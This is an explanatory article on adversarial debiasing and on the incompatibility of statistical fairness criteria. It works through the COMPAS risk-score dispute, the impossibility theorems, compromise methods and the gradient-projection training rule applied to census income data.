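# Adversarial Debiasing and Conflicting Fairness Criteria: What Can and Cannot Be Removed

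## Protected attributes, adversaries and three fairness criteria

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its predictions carry less information about a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or caste on which decisions should not depend. Engineers train two models at once. The first does the main task, such as scoring loan applicants or diagnosing X-rays. The second, called the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions are accurate. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s and still use it. Sartor and Susto (2025) name adversarial learning as one of the two usual approaches to fair classification, but add that it can be unstable.

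Reducing information about the protected attribute does not define what makes a prediction fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for fairness, nearly all of which are versions of independence, separation or sufficiency. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no model can satisfy all three. Anyone who uses an adversary therefore has to choose which criterion to enforce, and people, countries and legal systems disagree about which to choose.

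### Why deleting the attribute fails

A bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income, occupation and address, and an outcome, whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the bank then applies the model to new applicants. Training picks up any pattern that improves the match, including patterns the bank would not want to defend using.

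The records may also be biased against one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an employer who measures reliability by references from former bosses. If those bosses judged women more harshly than men for the same absences, the model will learn that bias. Accurate records can also be troubling. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans, and to the extent that past discrimination caused the gap, a bank that correctly predicts repayment from wealth carries the effects of that discrimination into its new loans.

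Deleting the column for race or sex before training, which researchers call blindness or fairness through unawareness, mostly fails because other inputs act as proxies, correlating with the attribute closely enough to stand in for it. Housing segregation makes an American ZIP code a fairly good predictor of race. A first name often reveals gender or ethnicity, as Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. The encyclopedia also describes a hiring model, loosely based on a real one, that marked down graduates of Wellesley, Smith and other women's colleges.

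Weak proxies can also add up. If an input follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best possible guess of a person's group from that input alone is right 54% of the time. With a hundred independent inputs of this kind, the figure rises to 84%, and with four hundred it reaches 98%. A browsing history can easily hold that many. So if sex helps to predict the outcome, a model that never receives the sex column can infer it from the other inputs and end up computing much the same function as it would with that column.

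Deleting the proxies as well would usually remove other information. ZIP code also correlates with wealth and income, and it would predict repayment to some extent even if it revealed nothing about race. A bank that dropped every input correlated with race might have very little left to predict with.

### Representation, predictor and adversary

An adversary is an attempt to get around this problem in a neural network without listing forbidden inputs. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network in two parts. The first, the encoder, turns each input into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and the second computes the prediction from that list. Training, not an engineer, determines what the numbers stand for. If sex is useful for the task, or is correlated with something useful, the representation will tend to contain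 it in some form.

The predictor is the model that performs the task and is meant to be fair. The adversary receives the predictor's output or its representation and guesses the protected attribute. As training goes on, the adversary gets better at guessing, and the predictor gets better at doing its task while making those guesses less accurate. The training rule determines how to combine the predictor's two goals in one update. The aim is for the predictor to keep the information in a ZIP code that bears on repayment and lose the information that reveals race. Where the same information does both, the predictor must either lose some accuracy about repayment or keep some information about race.

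Even if the adversary guesses the protected attribute badly at the end of training, another model might still recover it. To test this, researchers freeze the finished predictor and train a new model, called an attacker, to recover the attribute. Whatever the attacker recovers is called leakage.

### Five rates from one table

All the fairness criteria compare simple proportions between groups. Suppose a lender's model has sorted 200 applicants, half from a blue group and half from a green group, and suppose we know how every loan would have turned out. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

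| | Blue group | Green group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Here the predicted outcome is repayment, so an approval is a positive label.

- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true: 50% for blue, 20% for green.
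- The selection rate is the share of a group that the model labels positive: 50% for blue, 32% for green.
- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive. Of 50 blue applicants who would repay, 40 get the loan, and of 20 green ones, 16 do. Both come to 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model labels positive: 10 of 50 for blue and 16 of 80 for green, so 20% in each group.
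- The positive predictive value is the share of people labeled positive who are in fact positive: 40 of 50 approved blue applicants, or 80%, but only 16 of 32 green ones, or 50%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up, but the first is a share of all applicants who would default, and the second is a share of all applicants the lender approved.

"Positive" also refers to the outcome being predicted, whether that outcome is good or bad. A court's risk score predicts rearrest, so a false positive is a person the score marks as dangerous who would not have been rearrested. For the lender, a false positive is someone who gets a loan and doesn't repay it.

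### Three criteria and who cares about them

Narayanan (2018), in the conference tutorial *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, argued that definitions like these reflect values, even if they look technical. According to shubhamjain0594's notes on the talk, *TL;DS*, a useful way to see this is to ask who is looking at the model. A judge wants to know how many of the people labeled high-risk will reoffend. The defendant cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk, and society may ask whether the people selected are demographically balanced.

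Each of those concerns corresponds to a statement about the protected attribute *A*, the true outcome *Y* and the prediction *Ŷ*. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

**Independence**, society's concern, requires the prediction to have the same distribution in every group (*Ŷ* ⊥ *A*). For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates and is usually called demographic parity. The lender fails this criterion because its selection rates are 50% and 32%. Independence does not use *Y*, so it appeals to anyone who distrusts *Y*, either because the records are biased or because they correctly show a difference that injustice produced.

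Kilbertus relays two objections that Hardt and colleagues raised in 2016 to demographic parity, which ignores *Y*. The criterion is too weak, because an employer could satisfy it by interviewing the best-qualified tenth of one group and the worst-qualified tenth of the other. It is also too strong, because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. The lender's figures illustrate the second problem. To bring green approvals up to 50, it must approve 18 more people, but only 4 of the green applicants it refused would repay. At least 14 of the new loans would go bad, which would also harm the borrowers.

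**Separation** requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction has the same distribution in every group (*Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | *Y*). This is the general form of the defendant's concern. For yes-or-no decisions, it means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which together are called equalized odds. The lender satisfies it exactly. A looser variant, equal opportunity, applies only to people who should get the good result. It requires equal true positive rates when the positive label is desirable, as with a loan, and equal false positive rates when the positive label is "high risk".

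The moral idea here is that errors should not harm one group more than another, and how much this matters depends on what the label is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a higher false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair to them if the label keeps them in prison, but much less so if it gets them into a helpful program. Some philosophers instead compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Deborah Hellman treats a difference in that ratio as only a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. The lender's table supports her point, since both groups have the same error rates, but blue applicants suffer one wrongful refusal for every mistaken approval and green applicants suffer one for every four.

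A more basic worry about separation is that it treats *Y* as the measure of what people deserve. If *Y* records arrests and the police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, equal error rates in predicting arrests are weak evidence of fairness.

**Sufficiency**, the judge's concern, requires *Y* ⊥ *A* | *Ŷ*, which means that among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. For a yes-or-no label, its best-known part is equal positive predictive values, or predictive parity. For a numerical score, the corresponding notion is calibration within groups, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 should turn out positive. The lender violates sufficiency because 80% of approved blue applicants repay, compared with 50% of approved green applicants.

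Sufficiency requires a score to mean the same thing in each protected group. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Brian Hedden considers calibration within groups the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated by race and by sex will still be miscalibrated for some other group unless it is perfectly accurate. Hu concludes that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for everybody. This objection seems right, but it counts more against Hedden's justification than against wanting calibration for the groups people worry about most.

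Ordinary training often produces approximate sufficiency, because the most accurate possible score is calibrated in every group that the inputs identify, and a well-trained model comes close to that score. But when the data do not fully encode the protected attribute, full sufficiency may be impossible for any model, as Benger and Ligett proved in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. For example, if blue and green applicants had identical files but repaid at rates of 50% and 20%, a blind model would have to give them identical scores, which would be too low for blue applicants and too high for green ones. Withholding the protected attribute can therefore go wrong either because proxies reveal it anyway or because, without proxies, the scores are miscalibrated within each group.

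### Fair decisions and unreadable attributes

People use adversaries for two purposes that they often conflate. The first is to make decisions fair by some criterion, which describes how *Ŷ*, *A* and *Y* relate. The second is to prevent any attacker from recovering the attribute from the representation, a goal that does not involve *Y*.

If a representation contains no information about the attribute, neither does any decision computed from it alone, so every such decision satisfies independence, also called demographic parity. This does not guarantee separation, and it makes sufficiency impossible if base rates differ between groups, because a score calibrated within each group would need the information that was removed.

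Conversely, decisions can satisfy a fairness criterion and still reveal the attribute. The lender's decisions satisfy separation exactly, yet someone who sees only those decisions, and guesses "blue" for each approval and "green" for each refusal, will be right about 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%. If the guesser also knows who would repay, the decisions no longer help, because five in seven of those who would repay and five in thirteen of those who would default are blue, whether they were approved or refused. Separation removes only what the decision reveals about the group beyond what the true outcome already reveals.

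Fair decisions may even require using the protected attribute. When scores are distributed differently in two groups, a single cut-off will usually produce unequal error rates. The simplest fix is to set a separate cut-off for each group, which requires knowing each person's group.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that a model can select groups at equal rates and still treat them quite differently. It might favor a group on one input and penalize it on another so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara tests for this with a kind of attacker, a classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the explanation of each decision, meaning how much each input contributed to it. If the classifier predicts better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, whatever their selection rates.

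Wan and colleagues use different terms for the two purposes. They use "fairness" when a method targets a particular fairness measure, and only "mitigating bias" when it removes the attribute from a representation, because removal may or may not give fair results, depending on the later task and the measure. Benger and Ligett make part of this dependence precise by showing that if a representation satisfies separation, so does every decision computed from it. An engineer can therefore secure separation early and hand the representation on. The same is not true of sufficiency, which no later processing can fully recover from some representations.

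## The COMPAS dispute: why the criteria conflict

A dispute over a court risk score made the conflict between separation and sufficiency widely known. Northpointe's COMPAS software turns a defendant's questionnaire answers into scores from 1 to 10. One of these estimates the risk of a new offense within two years. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 ProPublica news investigation, reported that the software erred about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in very different ways.

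### Two readings of the same counts

The reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and searched court and jail records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted medium and high scores (5 or more) as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, those are the scores that interest supervision agencies. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

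| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, labeled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, labeled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, labeled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, labeled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

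ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates, which differed by race and so violated separation. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite error mostly favored white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, COMPAS had labeled 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

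Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its positive predictive values, which were roughly equal across groups. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The company argued that an unbiased scoring rule produces unequal error rates when groups have different score distributions. This defense relies on sufficiency, which COMPAS satisfied only approximately. Among defendants labeled low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. Both gaps suggest that COMPAS, if anything, slightly understated the risk of Black defendants.

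In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica confused the false positive rate with the positive predictive value when it stated that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who were labeled higher risk. Of the Black defendants labeled higher risk, 37% had no new arrest, compared with 41% of the white defendants labeled higher risk.

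Critics also said that ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that a significant gap in error rates persisted at that cut-off too. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

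A data error distorted some of the published figures. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year data set put the overall rearrest rate at 45.1%, when the correct figure was 36.2%. The error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome, either rearrested or not, so it doesn't depend much on how many such people the data contain. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

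Both sides use arrests to measure reoffending, but an arrest is not the same as an offense. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch Black and white offenders at different rates, both the error rates and the predictive values could be misleading.

### Chouldechova's identity

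Northpointe was right that some imbalance was unavoidable, and Chouldechova showed why with a little algebra. Write *p* for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. Correct positive labels then make up a share *p* × TPR of the group, and wrong ones make up a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. Since PPV is the correct share of all positive labels, the ratio of wrong to correct ones is

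(1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions that includes at least one true positive, whether the predictions come from a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, and the ratio between those rates equals the ratio between the groups' values of *p*/(1 − *p*).

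For COMPAS, *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, the Black false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9. The true positive rate was higher for Black defendants, which raised the ratio, and the higher-risk label was correct slightly more often for them, which lowered it a little. The base rates made some imbalance inevitable under equal predictive values, but they did not alone determine the size of the imbalance ProPublica found.

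Chouldechova lists three ways to respond when base rates differ. A designer can keep predictive values equal and equalize the false positive rates, keep predictive values equal and equalize the false negative rates, or equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ. The first option can greatly raise one group's false negative rate. If the predictive value for Black defendants were 59%, the same as for white defendants, lowering their false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be better in some cases, and one way to do it is to give each group its own cut-off. An engineer who trains an adversary on recidivism data has the same three options.

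The choice matters because courts attach penalties to the labels. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives higher-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties equals the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label added a year in jail, then with the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

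### An example with 1,000 people per group

Suppose a model has the same error rates in two groups of 1,000 people, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. The base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled positive, correctly | 350 | 210 |
| Labeled positive, wrongly | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 35% |
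| Positive predictive value | 78% | 60% |

The model satisfies separation exactly but fails the other two criteria. Group B has fewer actual positives and more actual negatives that the model can mislabel, so a larger share of the group's positive labels is wrong.

To raise group B's predictive value to 78% while still finding 210 of its positives, the model would have to cut its false positives there from 140 to 60. Group B's false positive rate would drop to 9%, while group A's stayed at 20%. This matches the COMPAS pattern, in which a positive label is about equally reliable in both groups, but people who are actually negative are much more likely to receive one if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. The selection rates would also move further apart, to 45% for group A and 27% for group B.

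The selection gap under equal error rates follows a simple formula. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, which equals FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR). If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the selection gap is 20 points × 0.5, or 10 points. TPR − FPR measures how well the model tells positives from negatives, so when error rates are equal across groups, a more accurate model by this measure has a larger selection gap. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if the model selects positives and negatives at the same rate, as a lottery would.

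### The theorem for scores

COMPAS produces a score as well as a label, but using the finer score does not avoid the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within groups; balance for the negative class, which requires actual negatives to have the same average score in both groups; and balance for the positive class, which requires the same of actual positives. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

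The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If actual negatives score *x* on average and actual positives score *y*, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and 3/7 × (1 − *y*). This is possible only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every actual negative must score 0 and every actual positive must score 1.

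Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions, but they don't guarantee it. The simplest score that meets them assigns everyone the common base rate, so it can't distinguish people by risk. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result also covers human decision-makers, so a court that replaced COMPAS with judges' own risk estimates would face the same conflict.

Independence conflicts with each of the other two criteria as well, although the exceptions differ.

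| Pair of criteria | When both can hold |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Equal base rates, or perfect prediction |
| Independence and sufficiency | Equal base rates |
| Independence and separation | Equal base rates, or a prediction unrelated to the outcome |

A calibrated score cannot satisfy independence when base rates differ between groups, even if it predicts perfectly. Its average in each group equals that group's base rate, say 50% in one and 30% in the other, so it cannot have the same distribution in both, as independence requires.

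Psychologists who studied educational tests had reached much the same impasse in the early 1970s. Their usual standard was a form of calibration, under which a given test score should predict the same performance for every group. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed instead that each group be admitted in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group, which is now called equal opportunity. Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that several such definitions are incompatible except in special cases. ProPublica unknowingly revived Thorndike's idea when it answered Northpointe by pointing out that COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, while 51% were arrested again, and labeled 35% of white defendants higher risk, while 39% were arrested again.

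### Settling for approximate equality

Few people would call a model unfair because its error rates differ by half a percentage point. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines how many more outcomes become possible when small differences between groups are allowed. Working in steps of one percentage point, the researchers counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have at once. Raising the permitted difference from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many workable combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

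A model can use that room only if it is accurate enough. In the 1,000-person example, suppose group B's error rates were each 5 points better than group A's, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%. The predictive values would still be 78% and 68%, more than 5 points apart. A more accurate model, with a true positive rate of 70% in both groups and false positive rates of 10% and 5%, would have predictive values of 87.5% and 85.7%, so the groups would be within 5 points of each other on all three measures. But a negative person in group A would then be twice as likely as one in group B to get a wrong label, which is about the ratio ProPublica objected to. A tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference when the rates are low.

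Bell and colleagues also tested five real data sets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census records. For each prediction task, they used an optimization program to search for a selection of people that kept the three measures approximately equal. The program found suitable selections of every size for employment by race in the census data, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50%. It found none for one Ukrainian exam, where the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys.

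The program was given the true outcomes, however. A suitable selection exists in many data sets, but a model that has to predict the outcomes from other inputs may not find it. The existence of such selections is a fair answer to anyone who cites the theorem as a reason not to try, and Chouldechova had already noted that allowing the predictive values to differ slightly leaves many possible error rates. But it is much weaker evidence that a trained model will come close to satisfying every criterion.

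### Calibrating the score and equalizing the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) noticed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the theorems apply both criteria to the same output. They suggest calibrating the score and equalizing the error rates of the decision based on it, with one cut-off for everybody. They prove that this works exactly when there is a decision with equal error rates for which, in each group, the share of actual positives is at least the cut-off among people labeled positive and below the cut-off among everyone else.

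The 1,000-person example meets these requirements for a wide range of cut-offs. In group A, 78% of those labeled positive and 27% of the rest are actual positives. In group B, the figures are 60% and 14%. A model could therefore give people in group A a score of 78% if they were labeled positive and 27% if they were not, and people in group B a score of 60% or 14%. Each score would match the share of actual positives among the people who receive it. Applying a 50% cut-off to these scores would reproduce the original decisions, with the same error rates in both groups.

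Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method can remove the error-rate gap in COMPAS while keeping the score calibrated. In a lending example, their method also produced more profit for the lender and a better chance of a loan for creditworthy applicants than leaving out the sensitive inputs did.

The example shows the method's drawbacks. The model needs each person's group as an input, and the cut-off must be known in advance, because a lender who required a 70% chance of repayment would reject everyone in group B. The decision's predictive values still differ between the groups, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. The scores also still violate balance, since people who do not repay have an average score of 37% in group A and 23% in group B. The method therefore suits a lender who only approves or refuses better than it suits a judge who sees the score and can respond to its exact value.

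In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) explored a different compromise, which keeps the score calibrated but equalizes only one kind of error. They define error rates for scores as averages, so the false positive rate is the average score of actual negatives. If the model serves one group better, their procedure randomly picks some members of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. They prove that no other method does better when starting from the best available calibrated scores. This is leveling down, because it closes the gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping anyone in the other group. Pleiss and colleagues call the result unsatisfactory and suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

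### Which combinations remain

The three broad criteria conflict, but narrower measures can often be satisfied together. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven measures for yes-or-no decisions: the selection rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, the positive predictive value, the share of actual positives among people labeled negative, overall accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. They found that any two of these measures can be equalized across groups with different base rates, but only five sets of three can, and no set of four can.

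Equal selection rates and equal positive predictive values, for instance, are compatible. A model could select 200 of the 1,000 people in each group and be right about 156 of those 200. Because the base rates differ, 43% of the people not selected in group A would then be actual positives, compared with 18% in group B. That might be acceptable for a scholarship with few places, but with a medical test, many more sick people in group A than in group B would go untreated.

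One of the five sets of three criteria that Defrance and De Bie count as compatible consists of equal selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. This set is less useful than it looks, because their equations make the true positive rate equal to the false positive rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) states this condition explicitly and illustrates it with an imaginary bank that screens mortgage applications. Among the applicants, 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers.

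The bank can satisfy all three measures by passing 30% of the applicants in every category, but then applicants who would repay are no more likely to pass than those who would not. If it passes 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each age group, it passes 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it passes 70% of those who would repay in each age group and 30% of each group overall, it passes 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young ones who would not.

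Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research center observe that investigators conducting audits often compare selection rates because they have no reliable record of true outcomes. If base rates differ and the screening is more accurate than random selection, equal selection rates guarantee that at least one error rate differs between groups, and the investigators cannot tell which. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining base rates before enforcing equal selection.

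### Are all the criteria requirements of fairness?

The theorems create a dilemma only if fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria. Hedden and another philosopher, Robert Long, deny that it requires equal error rates, and Hedden accepts only calibration within groups as a requirement. He gives an example in which people in two rooms each hold a coin of known bias. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in the first room hold coins that land heads 75% of the time and the other 20 hold coins that land heads 25% of the time, while in the second room the numbers are reversed. The best forecast is heads for every coin biased toward heads and tails for every coin biased toward tails. It depends only on the coin's bias, which is all there is to know, and not on the room. A forecast of heads comes true 75% of the time in both rooms. Yet among people whose coins land tails, the forecast was heads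 for 57% in the first room and 8% in the second.

This forecast does not clearly treat anyone unfairly, so unequal error rates alone cannot make a prediction unfair. The example supports a weaker conclusion about COMPAS, because a coin's bias is all anyone can know before the toss, while better information about defendants might well lower the false positive rate. Data about defendants can also depend on how heavily the police patrol their neighborhoods, which has no parallel in the coin example. A gap in error rates can therefore still be a good reason to look for a problem.

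*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes a contrasting argument by Deborah Hellman, that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe about people, while fairness also concerns what to do to them. Hellman objects to unequal error rates when they imply that wrongly punishing someone, relative to wrongly sparing someone, matters more for one group than for another. Loi and Heitz point out that her view is compatible with the coin example because she does not claim that fairness requires equal error rates in every possible case.

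Loi and Heitz start from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which in most cases requires that the treatment leave members of a socially important group worse off than others. They then compare two uses of uncalibrated scores. In a recommendation system, the lack of calibration is unfair because it leaves the users in one group worse off. In the other case, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores that give equal error rates, and this is not discrimination because neither group is worse off as a result. If they are right, fairness can require calibration for one use of a score and not for another, so an example about a recommendation system does not show that fairness requires calibration in a court.

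## The census income experiment: how adversarial debiasing works

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, described an adversarial method for training a model to meet a chosen fairness criterion, either independence or separation, and open-source software still offers it. They tested it on the UCI Adult data set, a collection of 1994 United States census records that fairness researchers have used as a benchmark ever since. The task is to use facts such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

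The protected attribute in the test was sex. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the base rate of high income in Adult is 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. Deleting the sex column would achieve little, because the column for family relationships includes the values "husband" and "wife".

### Two losses and one update

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. At each training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

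Adversarial debiasing uses two losses. The predictor has weights *W* and a loss *L*ₚ, which measures its errors in predicting income. The adversary has weights *U* and a loss *L*ₐ, which measures its errors in predicting sex. The adversary's input is the predictor's output, so *L*ₐ depends on *W* as well as *U*, and changing the predictor's weights can make the adversary's guesses worse.

At each step, the adversary's weights move so as to reduce *L*ₐ. For the predictor, let *g* be the gradient of *L*ₚ with respect to *W*, and *h* the gradient of *L*ₐ with respect to *W*. The predictor's weights then move in the direction opposite to

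*g* − proj(*g* onto *h*) − α*h*.

The first term trains the model on the task as usual. The second removes the part of *g* that lies along *h*, so that learning to predict income never helps the adversary. The third increases the adversary's loss, with a weight, α, that the engineer sets.

Suppose the predictor has only two weights, with *g* = (2, 3), *h* = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Leaving out the small step size that multiplies every change, ordinary training would change the weights by (−2, −3). This would lower the predictor's loss by 13 and the adversary's loss by 2, so the adversary would get better at guessing sex. Using only the first and third terms gives a change of (−1.5, −3), which still lowers the adversary's loss, by 1.5. With the projection, the change becomes (0.5, −3), which raises the adversary's loss by 0.5 and still lowers the predictor's loss, by 8.

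The projection can also remove a useful part of the update. If *g* were (−2, 3), ordinary training would raise the first weight, which would both improve the income predictions and make the adversary's predictions worse, but the projection would remove that part of the update too.

The version without the projection is older. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another. They attached a second classifier to predict which kind of picture the network was processing, and placed a gradient reversal layer in front of it. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The earlier part of the network is therefore updated using the gradient *g* − λ*h*, and any standard training software can run the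 scheme.

Gradient reversal can settle where *g* = λ*h*, a compromise in which the predictor loses some accuracy and the adversary still learns something. Zhang and colleagues' rule cannot settle at such a compromise, because the part of *g* left after the projection is at right angles to *h* and so can never cancel α*h*. The weights stop moving only if both gradients are zero. When fairness reduces accuracy, *g* is not zero at the fair solution, so the predictor drifts back toward accuracy, the adversary learns from the new information, and the third term pushes the predictor away again. Step sizes that shrink over time can damp this cycle, but the cycle helps explain why the method is hard to train.

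### What the adversary sees

The training rule is the same for every criterion. The engineer selects the criterion by choosing the adversary's inputs and examples.

- For independence (demographic parity), the adversary sees only the prediction.
- For separation (equalized odds), it sees the prediction and the true outcome.
- For equal opportunity, it sees only the prediction, and the engineer trains it only on people with one chosen outcome, such as those who do have high incomes.

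In each case "the prediction" means the predictor's probability, not its yes-or-no label, because a gradient cannot pass through a hard cut-off.

Giving the adversary the true outcome matters because income is correlated with sex. In the Adult test data, men are 85% of the people with high incomes and 61% of everyone else. An adversary that receives the true income learns those two percentages whatever the predictor does, so the predictor can remove only the information about sex that its own output adds. An adversary for independence doesn't receive the true income, so the predictor must also remove from its output the information about sex that comes from the real link between income and sex.

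Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, had already shown that the choice of training examples for the adversary determines the fairness criterion. Their example is a filter that flags dangerous content and should not depend on topic. If the adversary trains only on harmless content, the model can still use topic-specific slurs to recognize dangerous posts, but harmless posts on every topic should be equally likely to pass. They tested the idea on Adult with gradient reversal on a hidden layer. Training the adversary on high earners narrowed the gap in true positive rates the most, and training it on low earners narrowed the corresponding gap among low earners the most.

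Two of their findings are useful when few records include the protected attribute. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women gave steadier results and larger fairness gains than one trained on the data's natural two-to-one mix, though accuracy fell further. Having 500 examples with known sex, 1.5% of the training data, was usually enough to make a clear difference.

### What a fooled adversary proves

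The argument that the method works is based on the lowest loss any adversary could reach. Suppose the adversary outputs a probability for each group and is scored with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes. *H*(*A*) is the lowest average loss possible without any information about the person. In Adult, an adversary reaches it by giving everyone a 67% chance of being male. *H*(*A* | *Ŷ*) is the lowest average loss possible when the adversary sees the prediction.

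Extra information can never raise the lowest possible loss, and it leaves that loss unchanged only if it is irrelevant. So if the best possible adversary is given *Ŷ* and still does no better than *H*(*A*), then *Ŷ* and *A* are independent, which is demographic parity. The argument for equalized odds is the same, except that the adversary is also given *Y*. If the best adversary with both *Ŷ* and *Y* does no better than the best one with only *Y*, then the prediction adds no information about the group beyond what is in the outcome.

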